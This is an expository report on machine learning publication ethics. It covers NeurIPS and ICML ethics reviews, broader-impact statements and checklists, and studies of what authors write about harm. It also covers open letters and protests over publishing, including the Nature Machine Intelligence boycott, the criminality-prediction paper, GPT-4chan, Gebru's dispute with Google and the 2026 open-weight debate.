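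### The first ethics reviews

In 2020, NeurIPS technical reviewers could flag any paper that raised ethical concerns. The conference had appointed an ethics adviser, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, and recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who saw only the 13 flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets.

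NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, fewer than one submission in 2,000, though these papers had impressed the technical reviewers and might otherwise have been accepted. The call for papers allowed rejection solely on ethical grounds, although *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022), a later study of the impact statements, says it did not. The mistake probably comes from the separate promise not to reject papers solely for their impact statements.

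In 2021 the organisers sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, whatever its technical merit. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers accepted eight papers on conditions that all the authors eventually met. They rejected one main-track paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

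Bengio and colleagues described ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive", and wrote that they did not want to police submissions. Only some of the flags concerned misuse, and many were about privacy, bias or plagiarism. Common problems included tools for generating fake content, such as voice conversion, which is close to what the invented team built. Some papers also described attacks on real systems without proper warning to the people who ran them. Ethics reviewers usually asked authors to discuss the problem in the paper. They sometimes recommended limits on distributing data or code, the closest the process came to asking for research to be held back.

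The 2021 figures also partly support the worry that verdicts were arbitrary. About 200 papers had two ethics reviewers. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, both reviewers saw a problem in 39% of these papers, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed about the remaining 26%. The reviewers agreed more often than the 50% expected by chance, but an author's treatment still depended a good deal on who read the paper. The disagreement doesn't show ideological bias, since reviewers can disagree for many other reasons.

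The technical reviewers were less consistent about which papers to flag. As an experiment, the organisers gave 882 papers to two committees. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. The organisers found more papers by searching for words associated with surveillance and fake faces and voices. The chance of being flagged was therefore a weak deterrent for authors who wanted to hide problems with their work.

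Authors' reactions are harder to judge. Some told the organisers that the comments had helped, but authors replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews. The reply rate was low partly because nearly three in ten flagged papers were withdrawn and many others turned out to have no ethical problem.

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) notes that reviewers were still asking whether a technically sound paper could be rejected for ethical problems alone, although the 2020 call for papers had already stated that it could. The ethics chairs insisted that the reviews were not meant to be "punitive or exclusionary", but they found the ethical problems in four dataset or benchmark papers serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

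The chairs of the 2023 ethics review were more optimistic. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers had flagged 3.8% of submissions, down from 4.4% in 2022, and the chairs took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The main-track figures do not support this interpretation. In 2022, reviewers flagged 80 main-track papers without giving any area of concern, which the 2023 form no longer allowed. Without those papers, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% to 3.2%. The rate for datasets and benchmarks fell from 25% to 11%, which is better evidence of improvement.

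### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS required a separate broader impact statement for only one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that the new programme chairs had read a survey of the previous year's authors and considered the views expressed at a workshop on broader impacts. Those authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The chairs replaced the statement with a checklist that also covered limitations, reproducibility and research ethics.

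The checklist was part of the paper template, so the NeurIPS chairs hoped authors would see its questions earlier. One question was whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, which they could do anywhere in the paper. Authors could answer "no", and the chairs said this was not a reason for rejection. Reviewers were supposed to reward candour about harm, which addresses the fear that honesty would count against a paper.

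The change also meant that any discussion of harm counted towards the page limit, which the 2020 statement had not. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page to discuss societal impact, but authors could use it for other material, such as another experiment.

This change relaxed the requirement to write a statement, but it did not loosen restrictions on research, since the statement had never imposed any. The programme chairs could still reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, while ethics reviewers could only advise.

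### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still uses the checklist. ICML, the other large conference whose authors answered the 2019 survey, requires a separate statement, and the wording of that requirement is nearly the same as in the 2020 NeurIPS call.

| Conference | What authors must write about harm | Who can reject a paper on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | A separate statement on good and bad effects, or a note that it does not apply | The conference, after an ethics review |
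| NeurIPS 2021 | An answer on the checklist, which may be "no" | Programme chairs, in extreme cases |
| NeurIPS 2026 | An answer on the checklist, which may be "no" | Programme chairs, in extreme cases |
| ICML 2026 | A separate statement, which may be stock wording | Programme chairs, in extreme cases |

ICML supplies stock wording for disclosing a paper's societal impact. It says that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors may copy this word for word if their work raises only the usual issues, but ICML warns them that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper. Hecht and colleagues had discouraged such boilerplate eight years earlier. It seems sensible for a proof about learning algorithms, where theorists might otherwise have to invent consequences. ICML's *Research Ethics* similarly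 excuses authors from covering every speculative use of a general-purpose method. However, authors can also use the stock wording for a risky paper, and then it is up to reviewers to notice.

Under the NeurIPS checklist guidelines, a paper submitted without the checklist will be rejected before review, but "no" is usually an acceptable answer to the questions on it.

The stronger rules are in the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, adopted in April 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023) wrote that researchers could often reduce harm through "more purposeful dissemination" of models and datasets. Under the 2026 version, printed in the conference handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. Authors who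 find a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. The conference also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

This goes well beyond disclosure, because a team that put a dangerous model online with no safeguards would be breaking the code. But the code also asks researchers to give outsiders what they need to examine a system, including source code and weights, and enough information to reproduce the results. The voice team could meet both demands by describing its method in full and offering the model through a controlled service. It could also let users download the weights after ticking a box promising not to impersonate anyone, which would follow the code's own example but hardly slow down someone who wanted to use the model to steal.

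NeurIPS can reject papers that violate the code and can later revoke a paper's published status, but it uses these powers sparingly. The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers describes their work as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and reserves rejection for rare and gross violations. In past cases, authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

Rejection would also come late, because the handbook lets authors post a preprint before or during review. The code prohibits the "circulation" of research that facilitates illegal activity, but NeurIPS has no control over preprint servers. If the chairs rejected the voice paper in September, the team would lose a NeurIPS publication, but the weights could have been online since May.

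## What authors write when asked about harm

Since 2020, conference rules have led thousands of machine learning researchers to describe in print how their own work might do harm. Most name a harm, usually bias, loss of privacy or misuse by others. Few report having done anything to prevent it, and there is little sign that they see publication as the dangerous step. These statements come from many more research teams than answered the 2019 survey, but researchers wrote them while trying to get papers accepted.

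### The statements of 2020

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the broader impact statements from all 1,898 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on analysing threats and fairness. This statement alone raises the average for the 35 papers on language from 223 words to 340.

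NeurIPS allowed researchers to opt out of writing a statement if their work was very theoretical. To find out how many did, Ashurst and colleagues counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements by hand. They classed 185 (10%) as opt-outs, but 74 statements were ambiguous, and a stricter or more generous reading could have put the figure anywhere from 7% to 11%. Researchers opted out in a quarter of theory papers, compared with 2% of papers on applications. Many of those who wrote statements for the other theory papers could have opted out too. They may have found the exercise worthwhile, or they may have worried about how reviewers would treat an opt-out.

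To estimate roughly how many authors named a harm, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "negative" and "positive" in the statements. Negative terms appeared in 80% of statements, with an average of 3.6 per statement, and positive terms appeared in 90%, with an average of 4.6. The researchers call this a crude proxy. It misses harms described without any of the listed words, and it doesn't distinguish serious warnings from passing remarks.

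Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the same statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and sorted the contents into themes. The most common were:

- bias (24%)
- robustness and reliability (21%)
- privacy (19%)
- the environment (10%)
- interpretability, or whether people can understand how a model reaches its answers (10%)
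- labour (6%).

Some authors left out harms, mentioned them only briefly or wrote that there were none. Others discussed only the effects on their own technical field.

Malicious use seems to have been a minority concern. The word "malicious" occurs 113 times in the full set of statements, so at most 6% of them contain it, though authors also used other words to describe malicious users.

Going by the 80% figure, the review described in the 2019 survey would have required hour-long discussions of about 1,500 papers from a single conference.

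### Conviction or compliance?

Far fewer authors discussed harm in 2021, after NeurIPS made it optional. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's accepted papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 33%. In 2020, 90% of papers contained a real statement.

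The search could have missed discussions that used different words. To check, the team read a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of societal impact in any of them. With so small a sample, as many as a fifth of the unmatched papers could still contain one, but even then just under half of all the papers would have discussed harm.

Authors evidently wrote much of their 2020 discussion to comply with the rules. The fall from 90% to 33% exaggerates this, because in 2021 the discussion counted towards the page limit. The 2021 rules also focused on negative effects, so authors who had written only about benefits in 2020 had less reason to write anything. The third who continued are more likely to have thought the discussion worthwhile, although NeurIPS still encouraged it.

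Authors also had reasons not to write exactly what they thought. Prunkl and colleagues point out that researchers face social and institutional pressure to stress benefits. About a third of the 2020 papers had authors from both companies and universities, so an academic's statement often needed to suit a company as well. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it plausible that statements influenced which papers reviewers flagged for ethics review. If so, being candid about harm could get a paper flagged. Some authors may instead have overstated their concern, adding a sentence on bias because they thought reviewers expected one. And because co-authors share a statement, it may reflect the views of the most worried of them, the most cautious, or whoever had time to write it.

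### Who is supposed to prevent the harm?

Liu and colleagues then coded a random 30% of the 2021 statements (231) for who the authors thought could or should prevent harm. They had drawn up their categories after reading 340 statements together, and a statement could fall into more than one.

| What the statement contained | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to society | 84 | 36% |
| Harm from using the work in an unsuitable way or setting | 41 | 18% |
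| Misuse by malicious people | 33 | 14% |
| A proposal for reducing harm | 26 | 11% |
| A claim that theoretical work has no effect on society | 18 | 8% |
| A remedy that the authors had put in place | 5 | 2% |

Many authors treated preventing harm as somebody else's job. Some told practitioners to take care without saying how. One team wrote that people could use its video representation method for purposes "beyond our control". Others left the problem to future research.

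Other authors argued that their papers raised only issues common to their whole subfield. One team working on clustering, the automatic sorting of data into groups, conceded that all such methods can be unfair or invade privacy but expected its paper to add no new problems. This argument can be true and still let every paper in a dangerous line of work escape scrutiny. The hypothetical voice team could write that all speech synthesis carries a risk of fraud without mentioning that, because of its work, a thief now needs only ten seconds of someone's speech to imitate them.

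The few proposals for reducing harm were often vague. One paper on an algorithm that could help identify minorities said people should make sure nobody used it in ways that hurt society. By contrast, a team hoping to work with hospitals listed specific settings that would make it harder to reconstruct patients' data. Liu and colleagues worry that writing about harms as if they were outside authors' control may strengthen the belief that they are.

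The GPT-2 interviews and the London survey showed the same tendency, but it is more striking here because NeurIPS explicitly asked authors in its guidelines to discuss how to reduce any harm they identified.

### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, stayed private. Of the public reviews, 64 recommended adding something to the paper and six recommended removing something. About half asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, while 27% suggested steps towards reducing harm. One reviewer of a modelling paper wrote that its authors did not have to "fix" two ethical concerns but should be able to talk about them.

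The requested removals included the sexes of the people in a dating example, a controversial set of images, some experiments on predicting attractiveness, and an example of an attack. Of these, only the last looks like an attempt to keep useful information from attackers. The ethics reviewer for a paper on voice conversion warned that white supremacists could use the technology to harass people.

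In 14 reviews, the reviewer made the same argument as authors did, that the problem was part of a larger one in the field. Reviewers sometimes gave this as a reason not to reject the paper. One wrote that the potential for misuse was hardly unique to one type of image generator.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. They also defended themselves, pointing to benefits in 15 replies and narrowing the intended uses in 12. One team said it "actively" did not want anyone to use its model in a product. Promising an extra paragraph is an easy way to satisfy a reviewer, so these replies are weak evidence of whether authors would have agreed to withhold a model.

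### Language researchers and the public

Researchers who work on language write about similar harms. For *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024), Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues extracted 1,580 ethics statements from 2022 and 2023 papers in the ACL's online archive. Two authors labelled the statements, with an agreement score of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third person settled disagreements.

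More than a third of the statements raised no ethical concerns. The most common concerns in the rest were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxic language and the environment. Of the 1,100 statements from 2023, 67% contained a disclaimer, such as that the authors followed the ACL's code of ethics or had paid their annotators fairly. Only 40% listed concerns, 37% described actions the authors had taken and 27% offered advice. (The categories overlap.) Authors could write an ethics statement without mentioning harm, as they could at NeurIPS.

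Karamolegkou and colleagues compared these worries with those of 200 people they surveyed through social media and mailing lists. They split respondents into ordinary users and a professional group, which included people who called themselves advanced users. The two groups were about equally worried about bias, fairness and misinformation. Ordinary users worried slightly more about misuse, privacy and toxic language, while the professional group worried more about the environment.

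The bigger differences came from the open questions. About a quarter of the ordinary users mentioned unemployment, compared with at most 10 of the 1,580 statements (0.6%, which the paper misprints as 0.006%). Users also raised dependence on AI, the loss of human creativity, and machines that become conscious or hostile. Part of the gap comes from the task, since an author writing about one translation system has less reason to mention mass unemployment than someone asked about the technology as a whole.

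Restricting publication would do little about several of the public's distinctive worries. For example, a company can replace its translators with software whose weights it has never released. The two groups had fairly similar views on misuse, which withholding research might reduce, but the survey asked neither group what researchers should publish.

### The safeguards question

The NeurIPS checklist now comes closer to asking about restriction, with a question on whether the paper describes safeguards for "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), a study of the 2024 checklist, lists it among the questions the organisers carried over from earlier years. The guidelines give pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples of high-risk releases. They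 list usage rules, restricted access and safety filters as possible safeguards, but note that effective ones are hard to provide.

Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" (not applicable) and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers see the answers and treat them as one factor in judging the paper, according to the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on AI exercise coaching.

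The question covers data and models but not ideas, methods or code. If the voice team kept its weights on its own server, it could answer "yes" and describe the controls. If it released no model but published complete instructions for building one, "N/A" would be a natural answer, even though a competent fraudster could follow them.

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained AI agents to do machine learning research. They answered "N/A" because the paper did not currently release any high-risk models or scraped data. Yet in their appendix they describe the work as dual-use and warn that malicious people could repurpose such an agent to build surveillance tools, make deepfakes or find weaknesses to exploit in cyberattacks.

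The "N/A" answer is defensible as a statement about what Cai and colleagues had released, since they report elsewhere on the checklist that they had not yet provided links to their code or finished documenting their new tasks and data. But the guidelines reserve "N/A" for papers that pose "no such risks", which is hard to reconcile with the appendix. The paper also includes the training settings and the main prompts for generating the tasks, so a reader with enough computing power could attempt something similar. The main protection it describes is running the agents in an isolated environment during testing, which protects the computers involved but wouldn't hinder somebody who trained their own agent.

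KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) had no data or models to release with *Beyond Disclosure*, a legal paper on privacy. They still added, although the checklist doesn't ask about it, that they described techniques for extracting personal data from models in no more detail than earlier papers had. They had apparently considered whether the text itself could help an attacker and decided that it revealed nothing new.

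Nobody appears to have counted the answers to the safeguards question across a whole NeurIPS conference. The nearest figure comes from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology that uses a different checklist. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analyses the checklists of the conference's 1,809 main-track papers and finds that over half of authors dismissed the question about the risks and impacts of their work, even though they apparently knew their answers would become public. They complied more with the questions on reproducibility. This fits a field where the norm of sharing methods is older and stronger than the norm of discussing harm.

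The study treats these dismissals as a breach of the computing profession's code of ethics. This seems too harsh, since a paper on the grammar of a dead language may pose no risk worth discussing. Somebody would have to read the papers to tell harmless ones like this from risky ones whose authors skipped the question.

### Publication as the hazard

None of these studies counted how often authors wrote that publication itself was dangerous, or that they had withheld something. The 2021 statements give a rough upper limit for withholding, because keeping back code or weights to prevent misuse would count as a remedy already in place, and only five of the 231 statements described one. Allowing for sampling error, the share among all the 2021 statements is probably between 1% and 5%. One of the five remedies was a faster algorithm that used less energy, so statements that reported withholding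 something for safety must have been rarer still. Liu and colleagues mention restricting access to code or data as a way to deal with malicious users, so they would probably have noticed if many authors had done it.

Authors could also have explained such a decision elsewhere in the paper. Karamolegkou and colleagues quote a language paper whose authors would share their dataset only with people who signed an agreement, a form of structured access. In their count, Karamolegkou and colleagues grouped this with other actions taken, such as using properly licensed data, and did not count access restrictions separately.

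When authors discussed malicious people, they usually wrote about the harm those people might later do with a finished tool. Some came closer to treating the knowledge itself as the hazard. One paper on checking neural networks for flaws noted that its findings could help developers fix the flaws and help attackers exploit them. Another team, whose algorithm could be used to copy a model by sending it queries, agreed with its ethics reviewers that the dangers were "very real". The team promised to discuss the dangers in the final version and suggest research on defences, but did not offer to cut anything.

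Conference papers are a poor place to look for authors who think their work is too dangerous to publish, because those authors would not submit it. Impact statements may also omit decisions to withhold part of the work. The voice team could have written the same paragraph about fraud whether it had debated for an hour and kept its weights private or had never considered withholding them.

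## Open letters and protests over what should be published

Researchers choose whether to sign open letters, whereas NeurIPS required thousands of authors to write about harm. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers signed several letters about papers and models that other people were publishing, charging for or withholding. The two largest petitions opposed limits on publication. Researchers who asked for restraint objected to racist or deceptive work. In their letters, they never asked anyone to withhold a result because it would give attackers useful knowledge.

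People choose whether to sign an open letter, and the letter doesn't record disagreement. Three thousand people could sign one even if most of the field opposed it, was indifferent to it or hadn't heard of it. The letters are better evidence of what some researchers will publicly support and which decision-makers they trust.

### The boycott of a subscription journal

On 28 April 2018, a pledge went online not to submit papers to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that Springer Nature planned to launch the following January and charge readers to access. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, coordinated the pledge, and Retraction Watch (2018) counted 2,160 signatures within three days. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) quotes a *Science* report of about 3,000 signatures by 15 May, mostly from academic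 computer scientists. *Asian Scientist* reported that Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, also signed.

The signatories also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors. They wanted journals that are free for both readers and authors. The field already had one, which the editorial board of the subscription journal *Machine Learning* founded as a replacement after resigning together in 2001. Dietterich argued that free access matters most at universities that cannot afford the fees, and that it speeds up progress by letting anyone contribute. Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, had a different worry, telling Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) that *Nature* plays an outsized role in career decisions in other sciences.

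Springer Nature replied that selective journals are expensive to run, and that spreading the cost among many readers is fairer than charging a few authors. It also encouraged authors to post preprints, code and data. Preprints resolve much of the complaint about access, since most readers could have found one for free, but they don't address Roy's complaint.

A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article objected that researchers who moved from universities to companies were turning their work into corporate property and removing it from public view entirely, and that this seemed to bother their colleagues less than a subscription fee did. The objection was fair, because the pledge covered the price of published papers but not the work that companies never publish.

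The boycott did not stop the journal. LetPub, a directory of journals, lists it as publishing 152 articles a year, about 28% of them open access. Authors in *Nature*-branded journals can now pay to make a paper free to read. Kwon reported in *For a Hefty Fee, Nature Journals Offer Open-Access Publishing* that the fee was €9,500 when the option was announced. The signatories had rejected this kind of author charge.

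The pledge shows strong support for free access, but it is weak evidence that signatories oppose restricting dangerous work. A signatory could want a paper on a voice model to be free to read and still want the model's weights kept private. Dietterich himself later signed the statement condemning GPT-4chan.

### Predicting criminality from faces

In spring 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania twice announced a paper on software that would "predict if someone is a criminal based solely on a picture of their face". The university claimed 80% accuracy and no racial bias, and said Springer would publish the paper in a book series. VentureBeat reported that the university took down the first announcement after harsh criticism, then issued an identical one.

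The Coalition for Critical Technology wrote to Springer in June, asking it to withdraw the paper and condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. The group also wanted Springer to acknowledge its part in "incentivizing such harmful scholarship", according to IFLScience. More than 1,000 people signed the letter. Only some of the signatories were from the field, since they included sociologists, historians and ethicists as well as machine learning researchers, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Race science?* (2020) noted.

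The signatories mainly argued that criminal justice data is biased. Police and courts treat people of colour more harshly at every stage, so the records show whom the system punished, which is not the same as who committed crimes. A program trained on those records will learn the same bias, and it could score 80% when tested against them because it had copied that bias.

The voice model threatens people because it works, whereas the signatories thought the face software rested on debunked science and feared that publication would make it respectable. Legal IT Insider quotes their warning that a major publisher would be helping to legitimise "repeatedly debunked, socially harmful research". They wanted Springer to refuse its endorsement, so keeping the code or weights private would not have satisfied them. Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at MIT who co-wrote the letter, said in a report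 reproduced by the AI Incident Database that race science keeps returning "because publishers publish it".

Springer announced on 23 June that it would not publish the paper. Two days later it told VentureBeat that it had never accepted the paper. According to Springer, the series editor had decided on 16 June to reject it after peer review, and had told the authors on 22 June. If this is right, ordinary peer review stopped the paper and the letter made no difference. Springer kept the reasons confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers objected to the science, the potential harm or both.

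Some computer scientists objected in principle to campaigns of this kind. *An Open Letter to the Communications of the ACM* (2020), addressed to the magazine of the main professional society for computing, complained of boycotts, public shaming and attempts to get people fired. Its early signatories included Judea Pearl, Scott Aaronson and Pedro Domingos. Domingos had attacked the NeurIPS ethics reviews in the same month as the letter. The signatories wanted scientific work judged on its merit and debate kept free of "prior restraint as to topic or viewpoint". Fifty academics had signed by the time they sent the letter in January 2021, according to the follow-up petition, *Reaffirm core principles of scientific inquiry*.

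They did not mention the Harrisburg paper. Their principles would have let an editor reject it as bad science, so they could have agreed with the Coalition on that point. But they could hardly have accepted the demand that a publisher condemn a whole line of research, because that rules out every future paper on the topic, including better ones.

Researchers closer to the subject were divided. *Nature* surveyed 480 people working on facial recognition, computer vision and AI. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reports that some were deeply concerned about the ethics of the field, while others saw no problem with academic studies. The 4 in 10 who wanted to ban real-time use in public places might still want papers on the technology to be published.

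### The GPT-4chan statement

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, trained a language model on 134.5 million posts from a notoriously racist and sexist board on the forum 4chan. He ran ten bots on the same board without telling anyone they were bots. Over two days they posted about 30,000 messages, a tenth of the board's traffic (Mellor, 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*). He also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to the sharing site Hugging Face, where people downloaded it more than 1,000 times before the site restricted access.

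Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University were the contacts for a statement of condemnation, which had 360 signatories by 5 July. All signed as individuals, and most were from universities and company laboratories. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, and people at Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Baobao Zhang, who had led the 2019 survey on pre-publication review, also signed.

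The signatories wrote that the AI community lacked norms for releasing language models responsibly, but should still condemn clear abuses. They accepted that someone could have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. They condemned Kilcher's use of the model to post thousands of hateful messages through bots that posed as people. They did not ask anyone to remove the model's weights, although the case is often remembered as a protest against its release.

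Other critics did object to making the model available for download. Vee (2022) pointed out in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could use it to produce more such language. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said the company would probably have tried to discourage the 4chan experiment if Kilcher had asked. Hugging Face had restricted the model by 7 June, apparently before the statement began to circulate, so the statement probably had little to do with that decision.

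Kilcher called the experiment a prank and asked critics for one concrete instance of harm. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind who signed the statement, speculated in reply that the bot might have pushed somebody over the edge. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, made a stronger objection, which holds even if nobody was harmed. She said Kilcher had experimented on people, some of them probably children, without their consent, and that no research ethics board would have allowed it.

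Kilcher also reported that GPT-4chan did better than comparable models on a test of truthfulness. Delangue agreed that the result had exposed limitations in the test. The finding was real, but Kilcher could have made it without posting on 4chan.

Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* said the mass condemnation of one independent researcher looked like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". The signatories could have answered that 360 names against one person is harsh but that the misconduct was unusually clear-cut. Still, a company researcher risks little by condemning an independent YouTuber, so we can infer less from a signature about how that person would react if their own employer released something dangerous.

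### Google and the paper it wanted withdrawn

Google employees need the company's permission to publish research. The standard review is meant to catch trade secrets. News emerged in late 2020 that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review, which went further, according to The Verge Today (2020). Employees who wanted to check Google's own services for bias had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams first. Other sensitive topics reportedly included China, Israel, religion, location data and the oil industry. A paper on location data could endanger the people being tracked, but much of the list seems to cover research that might embarrass Google or hurt its business.

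The news came out during a dispute over a paper by Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru and several co-authors had asked whether language models could become too large and whether they increased prejudice. The company used a large language model in its search engine. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names.

Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, told staff in an email that Gebru had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although internal review needs two weeks. He said the authors then submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments (AI News, 2021). When a wider group inside Google reviewed the paper, Dean wrote, it "didn't meet our bar for publication". The main reason he gave was that the authors had ignored too much relevant research, including work on how to reduce the problems they raised (Fortune, 2020).

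Google and Gebru also disagreed about how she left in early December. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), Dean told staff that she had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru says she refused to retract the paper without further discussion and offered to leave after a suitable period if there was none. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google accepted her resignation at once and cut off her accounts. She says she was fired. In an email to colleagues, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she had complained that privileged people could block a paper "with zero conversation".

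More than 1,500 Google employees and about 2,000 outside supporters soon signed a petition calling the affair "unprecedented research censorship", Gizmodo reported. The petition later had signatures from 2,695 employees and 4,302 academics, industry workers and members of civil society groups. The signatories asked the managers responsible to explain to the Ethical AI team and the public how they had made the decision, and asked Google to commit to academic freedom. Many were also protesting Google's treatment of a prominent Black researcher, so the total doesn't measure opposition to internal review.

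Gebru's team wrote separately to Google's chief executive. They asked for apologies and for Google to offer Gebru a more senior job, and insisted that their research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests", Fortune (2020) reported. Some outside scientists stopped reviewing Google's conference papers, according to VentureBeat (2020). The protest was pointed because Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than anyone else. By February 2021, Google had lost several well-known AI researchers.

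Even if Dean's account of the missed deadline is accurate, it would not by itself justify the decision. A late submission explains why the reviewers had so little time, but not why the authors got no chance to discuss the objections. Missing references are a common fault that authors can usually correct before publication, and the conference had its own reviewers to judge them. But a company has some right to check the quality of research that carries its name, and the petition could not show that Google's stated reasons were a pretext.

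Gebru's paper was about the harm that AI research does, so most of her supporters presumably cared about that harm. Alex Hanna, who sent the Ethical AI team's letter, later signed the statement against GPT-4chan. A researcher could support the kind of review described in the 2019 survey and still call Google's censorship, because the survey described a review in which the lead and senior authors take part, whereas at Google other people decided and the authors learned the result. Google also had money at stake.

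### The open-weight letter and Amodei's reply

Companies, rather than researchers, organised the most recent campaign. In July 2026 a Chinese developer released Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights that came close to matching the best American models. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft urged policymakers to promote open-weight models, Fortune (2026) reported.

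Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is largely an economic argument. The signatories argued that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and stop customers from depending on a single supplier. They asked for public investment in computing and training data, and urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'.

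By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. The published list includes a few nonprofits and research groups, such as EleutherAI, but no individual researchers or universities. Google and OpenAI joined within days despite selling mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. AI21, Hugging Face and Nvidia, which had all held back large language models in 2019 during the staged release of GPT-2, also signed. Several signatories sell the chips or rent out the computers on which open models run. The letter is good evidence of what the signing firms want from Washington, but almost no evidence of what their researchers think.

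Anthropic did not sign. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) describes accusations that the company wanted to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei replied on 27 July, in a response published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

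In his reply, Amodei called for mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (roughly, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). He welcomed recent industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He also called for tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The signatories of the open-weight letter had defended distillation as a normal technique but agreed that unlawful copying needed a legal remedy.

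The main disagreement is over whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. The companies used the example of cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find a flaw and fix it. Amodei used biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. Both examples could be right because, as Shevlane and Dafoe argued, the answer depends on whether a quick remedy exists. If so, a single rule for open weights makes little sense, and testing for particular capabilities is the better approach.

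But Amodei did not say who would run the tests or what result should stop a release. These details matter to open developers because a company that fails a test with a closed model can add filters and monitor its users, while a company that wants to publish weights may have no fix. The signatories also wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That could mean waiting until somebody has used a model to hurt people, which would be too late for published weights because nobody can recall them.

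Individual employees did sign an open letter that week, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter was about the speed of development, so signatories could favour or oppose publishing weights. The first day's list, which akrolsmir (2026) preserved in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly a quarter of those who signed preferred not to be named, so letters that require names probably miss many company employees.

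### Which hazards and which judges

| Campaign | Who signed | What they opposed | Who was supposed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
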